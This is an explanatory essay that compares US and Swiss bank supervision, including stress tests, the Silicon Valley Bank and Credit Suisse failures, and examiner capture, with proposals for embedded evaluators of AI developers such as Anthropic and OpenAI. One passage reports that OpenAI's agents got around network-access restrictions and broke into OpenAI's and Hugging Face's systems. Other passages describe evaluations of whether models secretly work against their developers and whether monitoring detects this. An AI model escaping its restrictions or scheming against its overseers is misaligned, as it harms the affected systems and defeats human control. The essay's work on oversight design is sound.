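Publishing the model may also stop it from improving. Before the 2008 crisis, the US agency that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a stress test to set their capital requirements, and its regulations set out the model. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the agency never updated the model's estimates of how borrowers would behave while the rule was in force. The scenario for house prices was also too mild. The test badly underestimated the companies' losses, and in 2008 the government had to take them over. The agency could have updated a published model, but this is harder when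 every change means amending a regulation.

The main argument for publishing the models is fairness. Since 2020 they have helped determine how much capital an individual bank must hold by law, and a government normally has to show people the rules that bind them and let them object. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made this argument when the Board proposed to publish the models, saying that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (quoted in regreport.info, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025).

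Officials also make mistakes, and the affected bank may be the first to notice them. In 2025 Morgan Stanley asked the Board to reconsider the bank's buffer, and in September the Board agreed to recalculate it. The Federal Reserve (2026) then made two corresponding changes to the models for every bank in the 2026 test. It assumed smaller losses on certain loans and stopped treating highly rated governments as trading partners that might default.

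But banks have no reason to report mistakes that make their buffers too small. This is a good argument for letting academics and other outsiders see the models, and a reason to be wary of a system in which only the tested bank may complain.

The due-process argument seems strong when a test automatically sets a legal requirement, and much weaker when officials use the test only to decide what to examine next. An AI developer that had to pause whenever it failed a test would probably demand to see the test, even if keeping the questions secret made cheating harder.

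### The lawsuit and the new rules

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on major changes to the tests to make them more transparent and the capital requirements less volatile. Its announcement, *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024), cited changes in administrative law. Banking and business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the next day in a federal court in Ohio.

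Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests, complaining that it designed its criteria in secret and that the resulting requirements were "vacillating and unexplained" (The Star, *Banking groups sue Fed over stress tests*, 2024). They asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 unlawful. They argued that the testing framework violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

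The groups did not object to stress tests themselves. Banking Dive reported that they supported a capital buffer and the appropriate use of test results to set it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, they conceded that the promised changes might solve some or all of their problems, but they faced a January filing deadline and wanted to keep their right to sue. The two sides then put the case on hold, and in October 2025 they asked the court to extend the pause.

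In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published the models, along with a plan to publish them every year and to ask for comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's lowest projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the ratios of all the tested banks by at least 0.1 points on average. The Federal Reserve could make smaller changes without asking for comments first.

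Aiken and colleagues acknowledged in their memo that the plan had drawbacks. It could lead to a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Federal Reserve's model and share its blind spots. It could also delay changes while risks built up in areas where the test was lenient. They still recommended the plan, partly because banks could plan better if they knew how each business would affect their buffers.

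Publishing a draft scenario for comment can give banks time to adjust their balance sheets to suit it. They had that chance with the 2026 test, because the Board published the draft in October 2025 and the test used balance sheets from the end of December. For later years, the Board moved the balance sheet date back to September 30, about two weeks before the draft comes out. This precaution would be just as useful in AI testing, where officials could take a copy of a model before its developer learned what they would test.

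The date change does not stop banks from adapting to the model over several years, because the equations may stay much the same even though the scenarios change every year.

In February 2026 the Board decided to keep each bank's existing buffer until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The 2026 test went ahead, mostly with the 2025 models, but it did not change any bank's capital requirement. Michael Barr, a member of the Board, dissented from the decision. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he said that he had opposed public comment on the models because it would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening.

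Barr was right that the buffers were outdated. The banks' loans had grown by about 10 percent during 2025, especially in credit cards and business lending, and the frozen buffers didn't reflect that growth. But the freeze may not have made the banks as a group less safe that year. Their combined ratio fell by 1.6 points in the 2026 test, compared with 1.8 points in 2025, so new buffers might have been slightly lower on average. The freeze did benefit any bank that had taken on more risk than the others, because it kept that bank's buffer from rising.

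The Board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules closely follow the proposals. *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 to 1* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one causing the larger loss will count. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

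The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. Suppose the ratio of the bank in the earlier example falls by 4.0 points in the next test, after falling by 2.8 points in the last one, and its dividends stay the same. Under the old method its buffer would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 percent, but with averaging it rises to 3.8 percent. This makes planning easier if the larger fall was a quirk of the scenario. But if the bank has become riskier, it gets an extra year before it must hold the full amount.

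Barr cast the only vote against the final rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, told the Board to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. That change would largely remove the due-process problem, since a test without an automatic penalty could stay secret and change often. It would also give up the buffer's main advantage, which is that a bank cannot avoid it by arguing.

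The banking groups got most of what they wanted. According to CFi.CN's *Fed Stress Tests Become More Transparent* (2026), a Chinese news report, they decided in early December 2026 to withdraw their lawsuit, noting that the Federal Reserve now disclosed the equations, variables and coefficients before the test.

### How this differs from a horizontal review

A bank's stress test result does not depend on how other banks do, whereas in a horizontal review a bank can look weak partly because its competitors are strong. All 32 banks passed the stress test in 2026, and in a worse year they could all fail.

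Horizontal reviews are confidential, but each bank's stress test results are public. Citigroup's managers don't need to exchange anything with JPMorgan Chase to see how much it would lose in the scenario, but they cannot see the loan data behind the figure.

Officials use their judgment to decide what to do after a horizontal review, whereas a formula normally sets a bank's capital buffer after a stress test. Limits on dividends and bonuses then apply automatically if the bank's capital falls too low. A similar system for AI developers would help developer A decide whether to keep its promise to pause, because A could see developer B's result and would know in advance what B had to do about it.

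But officials can only stress-test for a danger they already know how to describe and measure. In the 2026 scenario, for instance, interest rates fall, but Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rates had risen and its bonds had lost much of their value. *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (Labonte, 2023) explains that the bank had grown so quickly that most of the stricter rules for large banks did not yet apply to it. Even if it had been tested, a scenario with falling rates would probably have missed its main problem. Examiners who ask several banks open questions about how they manage their bonds are more likely to notice such a danger before anyone has put it into a scenario.

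## Whether bank supervisors keep secrets and act on what they know

Examiners noticed much of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank failed before they made it fix the problems. This weakens the case for having AI developers report dangerous findings to officials in confidence. That arrangement works only if the officials act on what they learn and keep it from leaking, and outsiders can rarely check whether they do either.

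### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and venture capitalists. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money. The bank put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed more capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, and California's regulator closed it.

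Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own work. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Twelve of them were MRIAs, which a bank must fix as a priority.

| Date | What examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | The bank managed interest rate risk poorly | Gave advice but issued no finding, and rated the bank satisfactory |
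| November 2021 | It had basic weaknesses in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk managers and internal auditors were ineffective | Issued three MRIAs |
| August 2022 | These weaknesses remained | Lowered the overall rating from 2 to 3, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Its interest rate models were unreliable | Issued one MRA and planned another downgrade |
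| December 2022 | Clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year, and selling securities to pay them could mean heavy losses | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | The bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Used it as an example in a briefing to the Board |

This record looks worse in hindsight than it is. The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to the bank from 2019 onward, and it is much easier to tell afterward which of them described the problems that caused its failure. But several of the delays had little to do with missing facts.

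In late 2021, a new team of examiners considered rating the bank's governance deficient. They and their superiors decided against it, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022 and created a presumption that the Federal Reserve would take informal enforcement action, so officials began to draft a memorandum of understanding. Staff from several offices and the state regulator had to review it, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The memorandum had been in the works for more than seven months and was still a draft when the bank failed.

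Meanwhile, from July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive large withdrawals. The review concluded that this violated a regulation and should have led to an MRIA, but both the bank and its examiners treated the shortfall as an "operational" matter. Even a clear threshold rule does little if someone has to declare that a firm has crossed the threshold and everyone involved has a reason to call the problem something else.

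Examiners also seem to have put off a stronger warning about liquidity because they wanted evidence from a horizontal review, a comparison of several banks, planned for 2023. The review did find more problems, but such comparisons should make it easier to act, not delay action. Similarly, if developer A reports that its model can break into company networks, officials should deal with A without waiting to finish testing B and C.

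The Federal Reserve's internal checks did not catch the delay either. Examiners' hours on scheduled work at the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly. The Board's staff grade each regional Reserve Bank's supervision every year, and for 2022 they graded San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong".

Outsiders know all this because the Board published 25 documents with the review, including examination reports, letters and the unfinished memorandum. The Federal Reserve said that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy in this exceptional case. The documents show, for example, that examiners told the bank in November 2021 that its liquidity practices were below expectations, but rated its liquidity satisfactory nine months later. The letters containing these assessments would probably still be secret if the bank had survived.

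### A second review, and a dispute about the cause

The Federal Reserve later commissioned another review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Federal Reserve staff had done the first review quickly and with a limited scope. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, announced the initial findings in London on September 18 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026).

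Both reviews found that supervisors acted too late, but they disagree about why. The 2023 review partly blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law and a change of attitude among senior officials. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

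*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling rejected this explanation. Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than acting and being wrong, and uncertainty about who had the authority to decide. Starling also found that 96 percent of the social media activity about the run came after the bank was certain to fail, in contrast to the 2023 review's claim that social media fueled the run.

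The officials behind both reviews had their own records to defend. Michael Barr, who led the first, had been in charge of supervision since July 2022. Bowman had voted for the looser rules in 2019. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the former vice chair who designed those rules. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report. The material it has released is mostly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

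The two explanations are compatible, because examiners who already feared being wrong would probably become even slower if they thought their superiors wanted more proof. But outsiders can check the 2023 account against the letters and ratings published with it, which they cannot yet do for Starling's account.

### Credit Suisse

At Credit Suisse, supervisors took many more formal steps, and the bank still collapsed. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points requiring action, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. From 2012 onward, FINMA also issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges, and brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. In March 2023, clients were withdrawing so much money that the bank risked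 immediate insolvency, and its rival UBS took it over.

FINMA (2023) blamed Credit Suisse's collapse on the bank's poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. FINMA's officials said they had intervened early and firmly. According to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023), the bank's managers repeatedly resisted FINMA's instructions and demanded regulatory relief in response. Swissinfo reported that FINMA said it had gone to the limits of its legal powers, which did not include fines. FINMA now wants the power to impose fines, along with more control over bankers' pay, because Credit Suisse had kept paying large bonuses even in years when it lost a lot of money.

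The title of CDBF's legal commentary, *FINMA's admission of helplessness*, sums up FINMA's account. But FINMA has an interest in blaming the bank and the law, and its own judgment was sometimes poor. Only months before the rescue, it gave Credit Suisse full marks for its plans for a possible failure, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in December 2024 also held the bank's managers mainly responsible, but criticized FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

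Credit Suisse was still meeting its capital and liquidity requirements when clients lost confidence in it, as Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse* explains. An automatic rule triggered by low capital would therefore have done nothing. An AI threshold could fail in the same way if, for example, it measured how well a model answers questions about hacking when the danger was what the model could do with tools.

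### Evidence that supervision works

Bank failures give a one-sided picture of supervision, because nobody publishes a review when an examiner's letter prevents one. The successes are hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a simple comparison of banks would make close supervision appear to cause trouble.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its records of staff time show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank might be among the largest in a district with few big banks but would rank lower in New York's. The paper matches banks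 near the top of their districts with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

The banks that got more attention had safer loans and steadier results, and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is some of the best evidence that supervision does good, because the extra attention came partly from geography and not just from the banks' own problems. Local prominence could also affect banks in other ways, such as by making managers more cautious about their reputation, but that would not obviously explain the whole pattern. Because the study measures the time examiners spent on banks, it does not show whether their secret letters made the difference or whether banks behave better when someone is watching.

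Supervisors are not very consistent, though. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares how federal and state examiners rated the same state-chartered banks under the same rules. The comparison was possible because many of these banks alternate between the two kinds of examiner on a fixed schedule, which also meant a bank could not put off the stricter examiner until its loans looked better.

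Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners, so the difference affected more than ratings. In states where the state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. This suggests that the leniency did harm, but the evidence is weaker than for the other findings because these states may have differed in other ways too.

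If two agencies could test AI models and developers could choose between them, a developer close to a threshold would have good reason to pick the more lenient one. A fixed rotation between the agencies would prevent that and also show how far their judgments differ.

### Capture and weak escalation

Supervisors can fail to act for two different reasons. One is capture, where they come to see matters as the firm does, perhaps because they hope to work there or have spent years among its managers. The other is weak escalation, where they judge the firm correctly but their organization doesn't issue an order based on that judgment.

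A supervisor's findings give a rough idea of whether its problem is capture or weak escalation. Captured examiners should write few findings, or mild ones. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners wrote dozens, and the 2023 review found no evidence that they had behaved unethically, which looks more like weak escalation. But examiners who accept a bank's claim that a failed test is merely "operational" may have absorbed some of its thinking. The two problems can also occur together. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, cites earlier reviews that found both deference to banks and a habit of seeking consensus that delayed decisions.

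The study of state and federal examiners tested one version of capture, in which state examiners are lenient because they want jobs in banking. If that were true, their leniency should have varied with their chances of getting such jobs, but the economists found no support for this. Differences in resources and the greater weight that state examiners gave to the local economy explained more of the leniency. An examiner who is lenient for fear that a harsh rating will reduce lending in a struggling town is not corrupt, but the bank still benefits. AI officials might be inclined to leniency for similar reasons if their government saw the developers as national champions.

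The usual remedies for capture are rotating examiners between firms, having a second agency check their work, and restricting the jobs they can take afterward. US law already bars many senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave. Rotation can slow escalation, however. Silicon Valley Bank got a new team in 2021, and that team needed months to learn about the bank and hesitated to contradict its predecessors.

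To address weak escalation, the Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to send its head supervisors monthly reports on any matter where the teams were unsure whether to act. This should make it harder for concerns to get lost at the lower levels of the organization. But a report helps only if the person who receives it has to respond. The December 2022 memo about Silicon Valley Bank reached senior officials, and three months later the bank still had no enforcement action against it.

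*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI. It proposes that a named person own each important decision and that, before anyone acts on the decision, a record be made of who objected and what became of the objection. A decision owner who overrides a warning must give a reason in writing. Objectors would stay anonymous to the public so that junior staff could speak up safely. An outside supervisor would have the authority to stop a system, but the paper treats that authority as unproven until someone has used or tested it. The written reason is probably the most useful part for a confidential supervisor, because it takes little effort and means that somebody has to defend a decision not to act.

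Another remedy is to give supervisors less discretion. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Federal Reserve make its escalation procedures clearer. It also repeated its advice that Congress consider requiring regulators to act on warning signs other than low capital. Such a requirement would have fit the case of Silicon Valley Bank, whose management and liquidity looked weak long before its official capital did. But these signs are harder to measure than capital, so an automatic rule would sometimes punish healthy banks.

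### The August 2026 rule

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks and limits reviews of past conduct, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The rule also contains the stricter test for MRAs, based on legal violations and material harm.

Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, provides the best argument for having examiners write fewer findings, since each one should then get more attention. Of the bank's 31 open findings, 13 were about computer systems, data or information security, six were about liquidity, and only one was about interest rate risk. A manager who read the whole list could easily have missed what was about to destroy the bank. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examination had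 come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners needed to direct their existing powers at core financial risks.

The same bank also provides the best argument against the rule. Its examiners already thought they needed more proof, and the delay helped to ruin the bank. When they criticized its planning for withdrawals in November 2021, interest rates were near zero and the bank had been growing fast. A generous official might have accepted that material harm was a reasonable expectation, but a cautious one, worried about a complaint from the bank, would probably have waited. The six most relevant findings might then have become optional advice. Examiners had already tried optional advice on the bank's interest rate problem for two years without success.

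Computer security findings can matter to a bank's finances too, since a serious attack could stop the bank from paying its customers. An examiner may find it hard to prove that risk before an attack happens.

The Federal Reserve has adopted a similar test, and Bowman has reduced its supervision division by about 30 percent. Yet on November 25 she called for faster action on risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). The Fed could achieve both aims if examiners drop minor matters and senior officials back them on major ones. But if examiners are as afraid of being wrong as Starling found, a higher standard of proof seems more likely to slow them down.

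### Whether supervisors keep secrets

A bank's confidential information can reach another firm when an examiner changes jobs. In 2014, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York went to work for Goldman Sachs. While he was there, a former colleague still at the New York Fed gave him confidential documents about a bank that Goldman was advising. Both men pleaded guilty to stealing government property. Goldman paid penalties of $50 million to New York State's regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

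A much larger leak came from a hack of the OCC's email, which the agency discovered in February 2025. An intruder had used an administrator's account to get into employees' email. In April the OCC told Congress that this was a major incident because the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in examinations. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been reading the emails of about 100 officials for more than a year and had access to roughly 150,000 messages. Some large banks then sent the agency less information electronically.

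That reaction undermines the argument that secrecy makes banks candid. Banks have good reason to share less when examiners fail to protect what they learn. The secrecy rules do little to help because they bind banks and officials but not hackers.

When the agencies limited the sending and storage of sensitive information in July 2026, they also promised to notify banks within 72 hours if someone compromised the banks' data, as Sanneh reported. This promise is weaker than the banks' own duty to report breaches. A formal rule requires a bank to tell its regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours, while the regulators made their promise in a memo that nobody can enforce, as Pape (2026) explains in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The promise would also have done little about the OCC breach, because the agency took more than a year to notice the intruder and couldn't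 have notified anyone before then.

The agencies' other measure, reviewing some documents on site instead of collecting them, is more valuable because a hacker who gets into an agency's email cannot steal a document the agency never copied. But examiners may later struggle to prove what they saw, especially if the bank disputes it or has changed its records. They could reduce this risk by having the bank preserve a sealed copy.

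The same approach would suit AI, where a leak could be far more dangerous than the leak of a bank rating. Officials could test each developer's model at that developer's offices and leave the elicitation methods there, taking away only the result and enough detail to repeat the test elsewhere. But they would still need to bring the results from different developers together to compare them, and a hacker could steal that comparison.

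## Who sees AI developers' capability findings today

No agency examines all the leading AI developers the way US supervisors examine large banks. Some developers have invited in outside evaluators, the US government tests some models before release, a few laws require reports, and the companies share some information with each other. How close any of this comes to bank supervision depends partly on whether a developer can refuse to show a finding, who decides what becomes public, whether anyone compares rival developers, and whether anyone can order a developer to change course.

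### Amodei's appeal to banking

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on AI developers to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster. The other was that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked outside computer systems during work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

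According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

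Amodei's first remedy was for every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

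*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that employee-like access matters because some dangers appear long before a model's release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Outsiders also could not check whether the company's monitoring covered every use of the model, or how staff responded to warnings. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incident is good evidence for the argument.

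An evaluator inside developer A would see its model's score on the practice networks rise from two to fourteen as the testers improved their tools. An outsider who read only the final report might see one score and not know how hard the testers had tried.

### The powers that evaluators lack

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that Amodei's evaluators would have far less power than bank supervisors. Her argument appears in ifeng.com's *Anthropic Proposes “Bank-Style Supervision”* (2026), a Chinese report of the CNBC article. Like examiners at large banks, the evaluators would have access to internal systems and staff. But they could only investigate and report, while the government can also make a bank drop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. If the AI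 company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks they would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

Hill acknowledges that bank supervision has flaws. Supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, people often accuse them of being too close to the banks, and the cost of constant supervision can favor large firms over small ones. She also stresses that examiners work within a detailed legal framework. Frontier AI has no comparable rules on what developers may not do, how much discretion an evaluator has, or what follows from a serious finding. She thinks giving evaluators more power without such rules would not work.

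Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that Anthropic's plan lacks three things bank supervision depends on: funding that the bank cannot withhold, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act at the end of those steps. Banks do fund some of their supervisors. The OCC, for example, gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises. But these fees are compulsory, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding.

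One proposal would have all participating developers pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. An evaluator with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

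A contract could create this power before any law did, but a developer would have to sign it. The developer could also insist on exceptions for the most important cases, or refuse to renew. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need legislation.

At the cybersecurity company XBOW, Albert Ziegler leads a team that has tested unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He told CNBC that evaluators cannot veto a release, but that a finding can force a company to make an informed decision beforehand.

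An episode from earlier in 2026 shows what that pressure can achieve. Anthropic had published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument using material that Anthropic had not made public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its review of the original so that readers could see what had changed. METR could only say publicly what was wrong, whereas a bank examiner could have required a correction. Public criticism still seems better than a private warning that Anthropic could ignore.

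### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff had started working with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their reasoning and whatever evidence they can. The company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

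The METR team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood” with Employee-Level Access* (2026), adds that METR's staff received company laptops, desks, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

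METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories the two set beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. A bank has much less freedom to publish what its examiners find, since confidential supervisory information belongs to the agency, but it cannot redact an examiner's report.

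Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that access on these terms makes METR independent. She told CNBC that an outside body should decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what they may examine and where they must report their findings. A bank, by comparison, cannot appoint its own examiner. Raji also raised suspicions of financial, ideological and personal ties between METR and the developers, and noted that METR has almost no duty to rotate its staff and has recruited from the developers. A former Anthropic researcher, for example, had recently joined METR to work on embedded evaluations.

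These concerns are reasonable, but few people outside the companies understand advanced models well enough to do this work. AI evaluators could still adopt bank examiners' rules on rotation and later jobs without waiting for more experts.

Anthropic does not say that voluntary access is enough. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has said that the company cannot check its own homework and wants to work with the government. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation.

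### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's first large assessment under this kind of access tested how well the arrangement informs outsiders. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup is closely related to a capability threshold, because a model that can do much of the work of building its successor may leave people less time to notice other dangers.

From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied the company's internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR depended on Anthropic for this access. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

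METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, so Anthropic did not use the redactions to hide them.

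Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from this assessment, not only the categories it described in October. METR began the work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also shows why it is hard to judge one developer alone. METR's main estimate used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many AI tests. Index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. A supervisor that could examine the same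 internal records at several companies would have a better chance of finding out which explanation is right.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf a week later in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

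Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but saw no reason why a committee could not read it in confidence. He asked for it by December 11. He added, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

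A bank could not simply give its examiners' letters to a parliamentary committee either, but a public agency already holds the evidence and can decide whether to share it. AI developers decide whether to share their own capability findings, and even a commitment to secrecy may not persuade them.

### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The evaluators get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers have, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only what its project needs.

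OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The accord's pledge is weaker than Altman's, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without treating that person like an employee.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions, and anything it could not assess.

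OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

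This rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a misunderstanding, but it could also keep an engineer's undocumented doubt about a test out of Apollo's reports. A bank examiner who hears a similar doubt can use it to decide what to examine next, even if the bank declines to confirm the conversation.

METR's first project at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, test intermediate versions of the model, and read the company's monitoring records. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

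Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make them safer, and will publish some lessons as they go. This work may reduce danger more directly than an audit would, but Goodfire is not the best judge of safeguards it helps build.

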